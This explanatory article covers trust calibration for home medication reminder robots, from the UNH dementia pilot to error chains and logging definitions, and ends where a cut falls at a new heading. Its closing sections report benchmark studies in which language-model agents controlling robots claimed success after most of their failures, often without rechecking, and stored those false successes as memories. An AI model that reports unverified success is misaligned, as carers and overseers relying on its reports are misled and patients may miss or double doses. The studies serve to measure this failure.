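# Trust Calibration for Robots That Give Medication and Health Reminders

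## Reminder robots and what calibrated trust means

A reminder robot prompts a person, by voice or on a screen, to take a medicine, drink, eat, exercise or wash. Some models also record whether the person did so. Relatives and care workers rely on those prompts and records when they go out for an hour, skip a phone call or decide against giving a second dose. Trust calibration means matching people's confidence in the robot to how often it is right. Most of the concepts come from research on autopilots, alarms and factory controls, because few researchers have yet studied trust in reminder robots.

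Brenda and Brian Marquis, both 59, share an apartment in Durham, New Hampshire, with a wheeled robot they call Robbie. Brian has dementia and a traumatic brain injury from a 2012 car crash. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. O'Brien (2026) described the robot's day for the Associated Press in *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*. Robbie, a Stretch 4 made by the Californian company Hello Robot, waits at a charging station between the kitchen and the bedroom and rolls out several times a day. It asks Brian whether he wants to exercise, yes or no. He says yes and stands up, and the screen that serves as its face plays a workout video. The robot also prompts him about lunch, water, medicines and his evening routine, and it prompts him to wash only after he has gone into the bathroom.

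Momotaz Begum, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire (UNH), runs the laboratory that is piloting the robot. Robbie's care protocol hangs on the couple's wall. In the home pilots, the researchers work out the routine with each family, according to *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025). One household wanted a reminder to go for a walk when the temperature passed 65 degrees Fahrenheit. Another needed an alert when a man recovering from a hip fracture tried to get out of bed at night. A third participant liked the idea of a daily reminder to wear the right shoes, then found it intrusive.

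In the scenes O'Brien describes, Robbie talks, shows video and moves about. Brian does the exercises himself, and Brenda still runs the household. But she now leaves him with the robot while she shops for groceries, which she used to order online. "Robbie's gonna take care of him," she said. Whether that confidence is well placed depends on facts nobody can learn from the prompts alone, such as how often Brian takes the tablet after the reminder and whether Brenda would find out if he didn't.

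Public statements about the UNH robot don't establish how reliable it is. In September, UNH (2026) announced that the robot "ensures" that people comply with its prompts and that participants had praised its reliability, but gave no error rate. Ten months earlier, Begum had described the robot to Sanborn as "a research prototype maintained by graduate students". Downs's (2026) undergraduate thesis, *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care*, followed two couples who had the robot at home for at least three months. Downs found that it delivered frequent reminders and eased the carers' burden, but did not perform as well as a human carer, and the team could not offer technical support around the clock.

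### Four kinds of device

The simplest reminder robots sit on a table and talk with people. ElliQ, a swivelling companion for older adults, extends the idea of a voice assistant such as Alexa. This kind of robot cannot follow a person into another room. Unless someone connects it to other sensors, it has only the person's word that they took a tablet.

Mobile robots can go to where the person is. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) describes an early one, Pearl, which had a moving head, onboard sensors, synthesised speech and a touchscreen. It gave older adults timed medication reminders and helped them find their way. Later designs use sensors around the home. *Applications of artificial intelligence in dementia research* describes CompanionAble, a robot linked to a smart home, which researchers tried with five couples over two days. The UNH robot also uses home sensors. In one routine that Downs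 documents, motion sensors detect that a person has stood at the microwave long enough to suggest confusion, and the robot drives over and plays a video on how to use it. Each step can fail. For example, the person may be standing there for another reason.

A robot with an arm can also bring things. According to Hello Robot's *Meet Stretch 4*, the Stretch 4's arm reaches 55 cm, plus 6 cm at the wrist, and carries 2.5 kg when extended. That is easily enough to hold out a water bottle while the person drinks through a straw. The robot can also help someone read the small print on a prescription bottle. The arm can make it easier to act on a reminder, but putting a tablet within reach doesn't ensure that the person swallows it. Demonstrations also don't always show the robot acting on its own. When a Stretch brought a colleague a drink at UNH in April 2026, an engineer was operating it.

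Automatic pill dispensers do less than other reminder devices, but they may record the most useful information. They hold medicine and release it at set times, and some can log that a compartment opened or that someone removed the dose. They generally don't detect what happens to the tablet after that. The evidence for using them in dementia is also unsettled. *Assistive Technologies in Dementia Care*, a literature review, found that some authors considered dispensers functional, while others judged them too complicated for people with dementia.

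### Who needs to know what

The patient needs to know both what is due now and whether they have already taken it. People with dementia interviewed for *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India* wanted personal reminders of tasks and medicines, and saw value in a robot that alerts others when something goes wrong.

A family carer needs to hear quickly about exceptions, such as missed medicines, and to know what each entry in the record means. The UNH group designed its system to meet the first need, and the scoping review *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* lists it as able to alert chosen relatives if the person has not taken their medicines. Making the record's meaning clear is harder. *Remindful* (2026) tested a tablet-based reminder system, with no robot, in two households. In one household, the system delivered 144 reminders over four weeks, and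 120 were acknowledged with a response such as a spoken yes or a button press. A carer reading that record would know that somebody responded to five in six reminders, but not whether anyone took the 120 acknowledged doses or missed the other 24.

Nurses need to know the time of each dose and whether the entry came from a sensor or the patient's report so they can decide whether to give a late dose, withhold it or call the prescriber. The needs of pharmacists and manufacturers are inferred here more from their jobs than from interviews with them. Pharmacists look for patterns over weeks that might explain why a medicine isn't working. They also have to get prescription changes into the robot's schedule, because the robot could otherwise give punctual reminders from an outdated one. Manufacturers need records of failures, such as missed prompts and wrong entries, with the room and software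 version for each. They also need outcomes from real homes to measure how often the robot was right, not just how often it spoke.

### Reliability, trust and calibration

Reliability is how often, according to the evidence, the robot does a stated task correctly under stated conditions. "Robbie is reliable" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the task and conditions. Speaking at eight o'clock, recognising that Brian and not a visitor is in the room, and correctly recording that he took a tablet are separate tasks.

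*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, is the usual starting point for defining trust. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See chose "attitude" deliberately, to distinguish trust from belief, intention and behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. Brenda might trust Robbie completely and still stay at home because Brian has a fever. Another carer might doubt a robot and go out anyway because the shopping has to be done. Behaviour is therefore an imperfect guide to trust, and questionnaires are imperfect too.

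Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, which can lead to misuse. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See call trust that falls short of capability distrust, though undertrust is now the more common word. It leads people to reject automation that works, as operators did with automated controllers in paper mills.

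*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) formalizes the idea by comparing *r*, the true probability that the machine succeeds at a task, with *t*, the user's estimate of that probability. Trust is calibrated when *t* = *r*, overtrust is *t* > *r*, and undertrust is *t* < *r*. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) applies the same definitions to teams of people and robots.

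Invented figures can illustrate the effects of overtrust and undertrust. Suppose a robot logs two doses a day as taken, or 60 in a month, and a son believes that 98% of those entries are right when the true figure is 85%. He expects about one wrong entry a month, but there are nine, so his overtrust leaves about eight missed doses unsuspected. Now suppose the same robot gives its morning prompt on time on 97% of days, but the son saw one conspicuous failure and puts the figure at 70%. Because of this undertrust, he telephones every morning, thirty times a month, to cover nine expected failures when there is about one.

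One man can make both errors about the same machine. He lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which is trust that varies by function instead of applying to the device as a whole. They also describe temporal specificity, which is trust that changes as conditions change. Everyday experience is a poor way to learn either. A family sees hundreds of prompts arrive on time but almost never sees a log entry tested, so their trust in the reminders easily leads them to trust the log. A robot's appearance can add to this confidence. Aaron Edsinger, Hello Robot's chief executive, told O'Brien that if a robot arrives looking like a humanoid, "that expectation's going to be set so high".

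Okamura and Yamada also used a second, more practical definition, which compares the machine with the person working unaided. Under this definition, a user overtrusts when they think the machine is better than they are but it is actually worse. Their volunteers inspected road images for potholes and could hand each one to a simulated drone, which succeeded 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad. The researchers designed the images so that people working by eye would average above 75%, which made the drone the better choice only in good weather. By this standard, slightly misjudging a machine's reliability may do no harm. A carer who remembers 80% of doses unaided and believes a 97% reliable robot is 99% reliable is overtrusting by the first definition, but is still right to let the robot do the reminding. The comparison fits a home only loosely, because the drone's users had to choose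 one inspector or the other, while a carer can let the robot prompt and then check the pillbox.

*Between map and maze*, a review of writing on trust in healthcare AI, objects that the terms "overtrust" and "undertrust" assume a universal standard for how much trust a system should get. This objection is strong against judgements about a robot as a whole, but much weaker for a narrow task with countable outcomes, where a person's estimate of how often the robot is right can be compared with the true frequency. Calibration does not determine how much error a household should accept, however. A robot that is right 95% of the time may be good enough for vitamins but not for a blood thinner, even if the carer's trust is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

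Every version of calibrated trust requires knowing how well the system actually performs. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* acknowledges that it did not measure this, so it could only ask users whether they felt their trust was well matched. Similarly, the praise for reliability in UNH's announcement shows that participants trusted the robot, but not whether that trust was calibrated or overtrust.

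### Acting on a prompt and relying on silence

Using a reminder robot involves two kinds of trust. Human-factors researchers use "compliance" for doing what the robot says when it gives a prompt, and "reliance" for assuming that nothing is due when it is silent. This is a narrower use of "reliance" than Lee and See's. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines it as accepting the lack of a prompt as a true reflection of the world.

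False prompts and missed prompts damage trust in different ways. When a robot reminds people to take tablets they took an hour ago, they learn to ignore its reminders. After a missed prompt, they stop relying on the robot's silence to mean that nothing is due and go back to watching the clock.

The accuracy of the robot's prompts and of its silences also has to be calculated separately. Suppose the robot checks the schedule 100 times and a medicine is due at 20 of those checks (invented figures again). It prompts correctly at 18 of the 20 and wrongly at 6 of the other 80. That makes 18 of its 24 prompts right (75%) and 74 of its 76 silences right (97%). The robot has still missed one due dose in ten, even though its silence looks much safer to rely on than its prompts. The silences score well mainly because nothing is due at most checks.

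False alarms can make people trust an alert's silence less, as well as its alarms. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students steer a cursor with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Most of the students had an automatic voice alert to help them. Over 80 trials with 40 real failures, one version of the alert caught all 40 but added 32 false alarms, while another caught 8 and missed 32. Misses reduced only students' reliance on silence. Students with the miss-prone alert acted on every correct alarm but accepted 82% of correct silences, compared with 93% for students whose alert never erred. False alarms reduced both reliance on silence and response to alarms. Students who had them steered worse even while the alert was quiet, apparently because they kept checking the gauge.

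Findings from driving research are even less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* links frequent false alarms to lower compliance, but cites other simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally whatever the false-alarm rate. None of this work involved medicines or dementia, and Dixon and colleagues told their students in advance which kind of error to expect. A man who cannot remember whether he took his tablets may not recognise a false prompt. He would then remain willing to act on prompts and could take a double dose. His carer may well be the one who loses patience with the false prompts.

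Both kinds of error concern what the robot says beforehand. A self-report is the robot's statement or log entry about what happened afterwards, for instance that Brian took his evening tablets. External verification checks that outcome using evidence that does not depend on the robot's judgement, such as a carer's count of the tablets left in the box. It can expose a false success report, which is a self-report of success when the task failed, as when the robot logs a tablet as swallowed because Brian said "yes", but he never swallowed it.

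## Deciding what counts as a successful reminder

A robot can give a reminder on time when nobody is home to hear it. If success means that the patient swallows the right tablet at about the right time, it depends mostly on factors other than the robot.

### From the prescription to the tablet

Suppose a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, is prescribed apixaban, an anticoagulant (blood thinner) that lowers her risk of stroke. The standard dose is 5 mg twice a day, so she has one tablet due at 8 am and another at 8 pm. For each dose, the schedule has to be correct, and the robot has to issue the prompt on time and find her. She has to hear the words, understand them and take the right medicine in the right dose. Then the robot has to record what happened and tell a carer if something went wrong.

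The medication schedule can already be wrong when the robot is set up. *Etiology of Ischemic Strokes of Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* looked at people who had a stroke while taking anticoagulants. Of 187 patients on the newer anticoagulants with full medication schedules, 58 had a dosing error before the stroke. Four were on apixaban once a day instead of twice. Another was still on a high starting dose of rivaroxaban because nobody had reduced it after 21 days. All of these patients had strokes, so dosing errors may be rarer among patients in general.

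The person who enters the schedule can also make mistakes. *When a notification at the right time is not enough* (Rehm and Krummheuer, 2024) reviewed research on reminder robots published from 2016 to 2023. A doctor, nurse or pharmacist could set the reminders in only two of the studies, and twenty didn't specify who set them.

Issuing the prompt is the step engineers control most directly, but it needs power, working software and often a network connection, and it can fail in real homes. Rehm and Krummheuer cite a field trial in 16 households in which reminders did not arrive when they should have, and users often cancelled the ones that did.

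Finding the person and making the words audible are harder. *Experiences of Persons With Executive Dysfunction in Disability Care* (van Dam, Gielissen and colleagues, 2022) followed 18 people who had trouble planning and starting tasks, most of them after a brain injury. Each had Tessa, a stationary talking robot that looks like a flowerpot, for three months. Thirteen said they had reached the goal they set themselves. Of the other five, two withdrew because Tessa irritated or stressed them, and three missed its messages because they were out or in another part of the house. The researchers' dashboard showed whether each robot was online, and 15 of the 18 accounts stayed in use throughout. A dashboard like that can't show whether anyone hears the robot.

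A person who has heard and understood the reminder can still open the wrong box, take two tablets instead of one or forget the task on the way to the kitchen. *Therapeutic errors involving diabetes medications reported to United States poison centers* (Giarman, Hays and colleagues, 2024) covers 157,623 mistakes made outside health facilities between 2000 and 2021. In 31% of them, someone took or gave the wrong medicine, and in 10% they took or gave another person's medicine. These are shares of the mistakes that people noticed and phoned in, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen per dose. The person may also refuse the tablet. The record needs a separate entry for refusals, because the dose wasn't taken but the robot wasn't at fault.

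Errors in the last two steps can make a taken dose look missed or let a missed dose go unnoticed. A sensor may fail to detect a tablet that the person took, or an alert about a missed dose may go to a phone that is switched off.

### A punctual reminder that failed

Rehm and Krummheuer began their review after a failure of their own. They were working in a Danish residential home for people with acquired brain injuries, where they had noticed storage rooms full of unused technology. To avoid adding to it, they designed robots together with the residents and staff. One resident, whom they call Ida, cannot remember the events of a day or understand a calendar. She and her carers wanted something to prepare her for what was about to happen.

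Over 17 workshops they built Ida a green-faced robot. She could feed it a card for an appointment, press one of its teeth to choose the weekday and move a lever to set the time. The robot would play music as the appointment approached, because she loved music and had asked for it. In the workshop tests she smiled and sang along.

The researchers then left the robot in Ida's apartment, planning to return in two weeks. The next day, staff told the researchers that they had unplugged it. The robot had worked properly and played its music to announce physiotherapy. Ida apparently could not remember why music was playing, and she became so agitated that she missed the session.

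When the researchers reviewed their workshop videos, they saw that people had kept telling Ida what was coming. They told her she would program the robot and test the reminder, then stood around waiting for it and greeted it with laughter and a thumbs-up. She could follow their lead whether or not she remembered what the music meant, but alone in her apartment she had only the music. Ordinary reminders in the home also involved more than a cue. A carer agreed the appointment with Ida, mentioned it again during the morning routine, then came in, helped her get ready and went with her.

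This case involved one resident, one appointment and a song without words as the cue. "It's time for your heart tablet" is clearer than a song, and taking a tablet is quicker than getting to physiotherapy, so the case can't show how often spoken medication prompts fail. It does show that recognising a cue as a reminder is a separate step, and that helpful people in the room during a test can hide a failure at that step. A successful demonstration with a carer beside the patient therefore doesn't show that the robot's reminders will work when the patient is alone.

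The wider literature also paid little attention to whether reminders worked. Rehm and Krummheuer counted 16 studies that described a robot presenting the reminder at the appropriate time, five that described it repeating the reminder when necessary, and three that described it monitoring whether the reminder succeeded. One of those three robots repeated its message until the user acknowledged noticing it, which does not show that the user took a tablet.

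### Six kinds of error

Errors in the prompt affect what the patient does next, and errors in the record affect what everyone else does. The examples below all concern the invented patient's 8 am dose of apixaban.

| Error | Example | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Missed prompt | The robot stays silent at 8 am | She relies on the silence and misses the dose |
| Late prompt | The robot speaks at 3 pm | She takes the tablet too close to the evening one |
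| Duplicate prompt | The robot prompts again at 9 am, after she has taken the tablet | She takes a second tablet |
| Wrong prompt | The robot names another medicine or the wrong dose | She takes the wrong thing and may miss the right one |
| Dose wrongly recorded as taken | The log shows a dose, but the tablet is still in the box | Nobody corrects the missed dose |
| Dose wrongly recorded as missed | The log shows a miss, but she swallowed the tablet | Somebody gives her a second tablet |

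Recording a missed dose as taken is a false success report. Recording a taken dose as missed can also do harm, although it seems safer because it makes the robot look cautious. Suppose the patient takes her tablet at ten to eight, before the prompt, and then ignores the robot when it speaks. The robot logs a missed dose. Her daughter arrives at ten, reads the log, reasonably trusts it and hands her another tablet.

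People make this kind of mistake without robots too. *Direct oral anticoagulant-related medication incidents and pharmacists’ interventions in hospital in-patients* describes duplicate doses that followed poor handovers between staff, and two double doses meant to make up for missed ones.

The wording of the record matters even more because official advice treats a forgotten dose differently from an uncertain one. For anticoagulants taken twice a day, the European Heart Rhythm Association (2021) advises that a patient who has forgotten a dose may take it up to six hours late, but a patient who is unsure whether they took it should generally wait for the next scheduled dose. A robot that logs "missed" whenever it has no sign of a dose could therefore lead a patient to take a tablet when they should wait.

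### Harm depends on the medicine

Missing a dose of apixaban raises the risk of a clot, and taking an extra one raises the risk of bleeding. A single extra tablet probably does little damage in most people. *The Use of Direct Oral Anticoagulants (DOACs) in the Geriatric Population* (Badescu, Popescu et al., 2025) describes a study that gave 32 healthy men single doses of up to 50 mg, ten times the usual tablet. The only bleeding events were one prolonged bleeding time and one positive test for blood in the stool. But healthy men are a poor guide to a frail woman of 85 with weak kidneys, and single doses spaced days apart don't show what happens if a faulty log leads to an extra tablet several times a week.

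The harm a wrong reminder can do depends on the medicine. Among diabetes medicines, sulfonylureas can push blood sugar dangerously low, and metformin is much less likely to. In Giarman and colleagues' data, 29% of all the mistakes were doses taken or given twice. Across all types of mistake, about 18% of those with sulfonylureas had a serious medical outcome, against 2% with metformin, leaving out cases the poison centres judged potentially toxic but could not follow up. Wrongly logging a dose as missed could lead someone to take it twice, so a robot that makes this error with a sulfonylurea is more dangerous than one that makes it equally often with metformin. Metformin still accounted for 10 of the 17 deaths, and most of the 17 involved an error that had gone on for some time.

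Most double doses seem to pass without much harm. They made up 28% of the 289,699 medication errors in the *2013 Annual Report of the American Association of Poison Control Centers*. *Therapeutic Medication Errors in the Non-Healthcare Facility Setting Associated with Hospital Admission* (Nuguri, Kistamgari and colleagues, 2026) covers only errors outside health facilities that put someone in hospital, and double doses made up 14% of those. The two datasets cover different years and settings, so the comparison is rough. But Nuguri and colleagues found that heart and blood-pressure drugs were the most common cause of these admissions, and that people over 69, an age group that includes many users of reminder robots, had the highest rate, at about 55 per million in 2024 compared with 21 for all ages.

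The effects of missing a dose vary just as much. *What should patients do if they miss a dose?* (Albassam and Hughes, 2020) calls medicines "forgiving" if they keep working when someone skips a dose. Amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, is very forgiving because half of it is still in the body after about 50 days. Medicines that wear off quickly tend to be less forgiving. The share of doses a patient needs to take therefore depends on the drug, so Albassam and Hughes reject the common rule that 80% is good enough.

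Families can't always look up what to do about a missed dose. Of the 1,501 UK prescription medicines that Albassam and Hughes checked, 52% came with no instructions about missed doses, and only 9% had specific ones. Patients often don't know either. *An instrument to measure atrial fibrillation knowledge in Chinese patients* reports that 85% of those on the newer anticoagulants did not know what to do after missing a dose. A household setting up a robot should get this advice from the pharmacist for each medicine before anyone has to act on a log entry.

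### Why a log of prompts looks so good

Some invented figures show how small failures add up. Suppose the schedule is correct for 99% of doses. When it is, the robot prompts on time in 99.5% of cases. When the prompt comes on time, the patient is there to receive it in 95%. When she is there, she hears and understands it in 97%, and when she understands it, she takes the right tablet in 95%. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the chance of the whole chain succeeding is their product:

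0.99 × 0.995 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

Out of 1,000 doses, 990 are scheduled correctly, and 985 of those are prompted on time. The user is present for 936 of these prompts, understands 908 and takes the dose after 862. If the robot is just as punctual when the schedule is wrong, its log will show 995 on-time prompts. Few doses fail at any one step, but about one in seven fails overall, which is about eight a month at two doses a day.

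By the same calculation, reaching her more often would help more than perfect timing. Making every prompt perfectly punctual would save about four doses in 1,000. If the robot reached her with 99% of prompts instead of 95%, perhaps by following her or trying again later, it would save about 36.

The 86% could be misleading for two reasons. The patient may take some tablets without the robot's help, which would make her adherence higher than 86%. Errors also aren't always spread evenly. A wrong schedule affects every dose until someone corrects it, so "99% correct" could mean 99 households with no problem and one where every dose is wrong.

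Multiplying the figures also gives the wrong result if they come from separate tests that ignore the earlier steps. A patient who is drowsy from an infection may neither hear the prompt nor understand it. Separate tests would count the same drowsiness twice, so the product would be too low.

### A model definition for apixaban

The definition below is for the invented patient, who takes one 5 mg tablet at 8 am and 8 pm. The six-hour limit comes from the European Heart Rhythm Association. The other limits are examples, and her prescriber and pharmacist would have to set the real ones.

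| Step | What counts as success | Evidence required | Tolerated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Medicine, dose and times match the current prescription | A pharmacist or nurse compares them at set-up and after every change | 1 dose in 1,000 |
| Prompt | The robot speaks within 10 minutes of the due time and does not prompt again once she has taken the tablet | Time-stamped log, compared with known doses | 1 in 200 |
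| Person found | She is within earshot of a prompt no more than 30 minutes after the due time | Carer's spot checks | 1 in 100 |
| Heard and understood | She goes to the pillbox, says what she needs to take, or refuses | A carer watches some prompts from out of sight, with her agreement | 1 in 100 |
| Dose taken | She swallows one tablet within an hour of the due time (on time) or up to six hours after it (late) | Tablet count, plus a carer watching a sample of doses | 2 in 100, counting refusals separately |
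| Record | The entry is "taken", "missed", "refused" or "not known", and is correct | Comparison with the carer's counts and observations | Wrongly "taken": 1 in 200; wrongly "missed": 1 in 1,000 |
| Carer informed | A carer learns of any "missed" or "not known" entry within three hours of the due time | Carer confirms receipt | 1 in 100 alerts |

A dose is recorded as "missed" only if a carer or a sensor confirms that the tablet is still in the box. Without enough evidence for either "taken" or "missed", the entry is "not known", including when the user only acknowledges the reminder or doesn't respond. The three-hour limit for informing the carer leaves another three hours in which the user can still take a missed tablet.

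If a robot only just met these limits, about 95% of doses would go correctly from scheduling to swallowing. At 60 doses a month, two or three would still go wrong, and the record and the alert are meant to catch those. One household can't tell whether a robot meets the strictest limits, because it would take well over a year to reach 1,000 doses. The manufacturer would have to pool results from many homes.

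Patients on a twice-daily anticoagulant who are unsure whether they took a dose are advised to risk missing it rather than doubling it, so the limit on doses wrongly recorded as missed is tighter than the limit on doses wrongly recorded as taken. *Safety and effectiveness of apixaban use for stroke prevention during Ramadan fasting* cites a simulation in which missing one dose mattered less on a twice-daily schedule than on a once-daily one, which fits this advice. But for once-daily anticoagulants, the European Heart Rhythm Association recommends another tablet six to eight hours after the uncertain one if the patient's stroke risk is high. If her doctor moved her from apixaban to once-daily rivaroxaban, the household would need new limits as well as a new schedule.

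## Why a robot may report success when the task failed

A robot can log a tablet as taken while the tablet is still in the box, even if every part of the robot works. Reminder robots generally can't detect swallowing, so they infer it from something they can detect, and the inference can go wrong in several ways. The medication examples below are invented and involve the same patient, who takes apixaban.

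### The log describes an earlier step

Suppose a robot speaks a medication reminder at 8 am and its software logs "8:00 reminder: success". The entry is true because the software's only task was to play the reminder, which it did. The patient's daughter then sees a green tick next to "8 am apixaban" in her phone app and concludes that her mother has taken the tablet.

The app presents information about the reminder as if it showed whether the person took the dose. An engineer who tested only the robot would find every log entry correct. A robot with an arm can cause the same misunderstanding one step later if it logs "medication delivered" as soon as it puts the bottle on the table.

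### The sensor detects access to the medicine

A switch in the pillbox lid registers that the morning compartment opened at 8:04, and the robot logs the dose as taken. The patient took the tablet out, but the phone rang and she left the tablet on a saucer. On another morning she opens the lid only to check what day it is, and the robot again logs the dose as taken.

Better sensors remove some of these errors. A scale under the box would show that no tablet left it on the second morning, but it would still miss the one on the saucer. A camera could show her raising her hand to her mouth, though perhaps not that she spat the tablet into a tissue a minute later.

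How reliably a scale reading indicates that a patient swallowed her tablets depends on what she does after she removes them. The scale is almost as reliable as a person watching her if she always swallows them, but it will lead to a false success report nearly every time if she hides them because they upset her stomach. Testing the sensor's accuracy on a bench therefore can't show how reliable the log is in a particular home.

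### The acknowledgement is mistaken or untrue

A robot may report that a user has taken her heart tablet because she said yes when it asked. She may have been remembering yesterday's tablet, or meant that she heard the question and would take the tablet after breakfast. A person with dementia can sincerely give the wrong answer. The robot may also have mistaken a "yes" from a visitor or the television for hers.

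Users give some wrong answers deliberately. If a robot repeats its message until the user acknowledges it, as one in Rehm and Krummheuer's review did, a user who finds the voice irritating soon learns that saying "yes" makes it stop. Repeating the message can therefore produce more acknowledgements while making each one weaker evidence that the user did the task.

### The schedule is out of date

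A robot may report success when the task failed because its medication schedule is out of date. Suppose a patient's doctor moves her from apixaban twice a day to rivaroxaban once a day, and nobody updates the robot. At 8 pm it prompts her to take apixaban. She still has some, so she takes a tablet, and the robot logs it as taken. She is now taking two anticoagulants, but the log shows no error because the entry matches the old schedule. A sensor that could detect swallowing wouldn't help, because she did swallow the tablet.

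Edits to the schedule can hide missed doses. Suppose a patient's son deletes her evening reminder by mistake and restores it ten days later. She misses those ten evening doses but takes the other 50 due that month. If the robot counts doses against its own schedule, it will report 50 out of 50, although she took only 50 of the 60 prescribed doses, or 83%.

### A language model infers success

A language model can control a robot by reading the instructions and sensor data, choosing each action and writing the report. Suppose such a robot reminds a patient to take her apixaban, and its camera shows her going into the kitchen and coming back with a glass of water. The model reports that she took the drug, although it could have sent the robot to check the pillbox first.

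Some robots play set prompts at set times and fill in their logs by fixed rules. They write "taken" only when an event, such as a button press, triggers that entry. They can still log the wrong step, treat an open lid as a swallowed tablet, accept a wrong answer or follow an outdated schedule. A robot run by a language model can make all of these errors, and it can also write "taken" when no such event has occurred.

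The experiments below involved robots, mostly simulated, that moved objects, and software agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. The results show that language models often claim success after failing, and they offer some clues about why. None of the experiments tested medication reminders, so they can't show how often a model would log an untaken tablet as taken.

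### Two error rates in RUIBench

The most detailed evidence on robots comes from *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a set of 30 manipulation tasks such as setting a table or lining up dominoes so that a pendulum will topple them onto a bell. Two AI agents built mainly for programming, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Astra), controlled the robot. Each agent used 13 interfaces, ranging from commands for single joints to whole operations such as picking up an object.

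The agents received camera images, depth measurements and readings from the robot's joints. A run did not end when the agent reached the goal, so the agent had to decide when it had finished. A separate program then scored the run from the recorded positions of the objects, and the agent never received the result.

For each agent, the researchers compared claims with scores on 390 simulated runs, one for each combination of task and interface. The counts in this table are calculated from their published percentages.

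| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed | 117 | 110 |
| Runs that ended in a claim of success | 369 | 358 |
| Failed runs that ended in a claim of success | 96 | 78 |
| False claims as a share of all claims | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| False claims as a share of all failures | 82.1% | 70.9% |

The last two rows divide the same 96 or 78 false claims by different totals. If Claude Code has just claimed success, the chance that the claim is wrong is 26.0%. The 82.1% is the relevant figure for whether the agent would admit a failure. The 26.0% is much lower because its total includes the true claims from the 273 runs in which Claude Code succeeded.

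An agent can make fewer false claims of success overall but make them in a larger share of its failures. On three of the interfaces, Bai and colleagues compared single commands with short programs that Claude Code wrote to combine several commands. With programs, its success rate rose from 57.8% to 75.6%, and false claims fell from 27 to 19 per 90 runs. But the share of failures that ended in a claim of success rose from 71.1% to 86.4%.

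A medication log can have the same weakness. Suppose a patient takes 95 of 100 doses, and the robot logs all 95 as taken, along with four of the five she missed. Only four of the 99 "taken" entries are wrong, so the manufacturer can truthfully advertise 96% accuracy. But the log fails to show 80% of the missed doses, which her daughter may have bought the robot to find out about.

### Failures the agent could have seen

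Bai and colleagues also tested whether the failures were visible. They gave a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra the task instructions and the last camera images the agent had received, but no record of the rest of the run, and asked it to judge from the images whether the task had succeeded. They used 23 tasks, leaving out those whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune on a xylophone.

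The judge detected the failure behind 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. It also confirmed 95.4% of Claude Code's true claims and 98.7% of Codex's, so it wasn't rejecting everything. Codex ran the same model as the judge, so that model could usually detect a failure when asked about it separately.

Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims of success without checking the scene again, and for Codex the figure was 92.1%. In one run, Codex declared the task done even though it had reported that one of the four dominoes it placed in a chain had fallen over. A reminder robot that behaved like this might notice a tablet left on a saucer and still log the dose as taken.

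Checking each action separately did little to reduce false claims of success. The researchers added automatic checks on whether each grasp and placement had worked, and these agreed with human labels in 88.6% of 149 cases. They then ran 60 episodes under each of three arrangements. Without the checks, 87.5% of failed episodes ended in a claim of success. This fell to 81.2% when the agent received a report of each failed action, and to 75.0% when the robot also retried the action automatically.

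The counts behind these percentages don't show steady progress. The robot falsely claimed success in 14 of 16 failures without checks, 13 of 16 with reports and 15 of 20 with retries. Reports prevented at most one false claim. With retries, the robot failed more often and made one more false claim than it had without checks. Only two of 32 retries rescued a failed grasp.

Even perfect checks on each action would miss a task that fails when every action succeeds. Claude Code, for example, wrote a program that made a real robot arm place three dominoes without checking the gaps between them, then declared the task complete. A robot might likewise confirm that it fetched the right bottle, brought the water and spoke the prompt, even though the patient has not swallowed the medication.

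### When a false report becomes a memory

Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, built a simulated household robot that saved a report of each task and could search those reports before starting a similar task. The robot had to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard, then swap the mug and the cube. The simulator described nearby objects in words, so the robot didn't have to interpret images.

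At the end of each task, the language model in charge recorded whether it had succeeded, and the researchers compared that record with the actual state of the simulation. Three of the four models sometimes reported success after failing. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every run, although about 75 of its 306 attempts at the swap had failed. Claude 4 Sonnet made no false reports, but it succeeded in all 18 runs of the first task and all 16 of the second, so the experiment couldn't show what it would have reported after a failure.

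In some runs, a model did not start a task because it treated the task as already done. A reminder robot with this fault could count the morning dose as the evening one and skip the evening prompt.

The robot labelled each saved report with the model's own judgment of whether the task had succeeded, so it stored any false success as an example of something that worked. With up to three memories available, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek did slightly better. Qwen3 Coder did slightly better at filling the cupboard and slightly worse at the swap. Shaji and colleagues suspect that wrongly labelled memories explain the mixed results, but they didn't test the robot with correct labels for comparison.

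A reminder robot might call to a patient from the hallway, hear "yes" and record the method as successful, even though she took nothing. This false entry would mislead anyone who reads the log. If the robot learns from its log rather than following fixed rules, the entry could also lead it to call from the hallway again the next day, and the patient could miss another dose.

All four models date from 2025, and the researchers ran two of them in heavily compressed versions, which can perform worse. The models' error rates shouldn't be applied to current models. But the agents in RUIBench were much newer and still claimed success after most of their failures.

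### How much the rates vary

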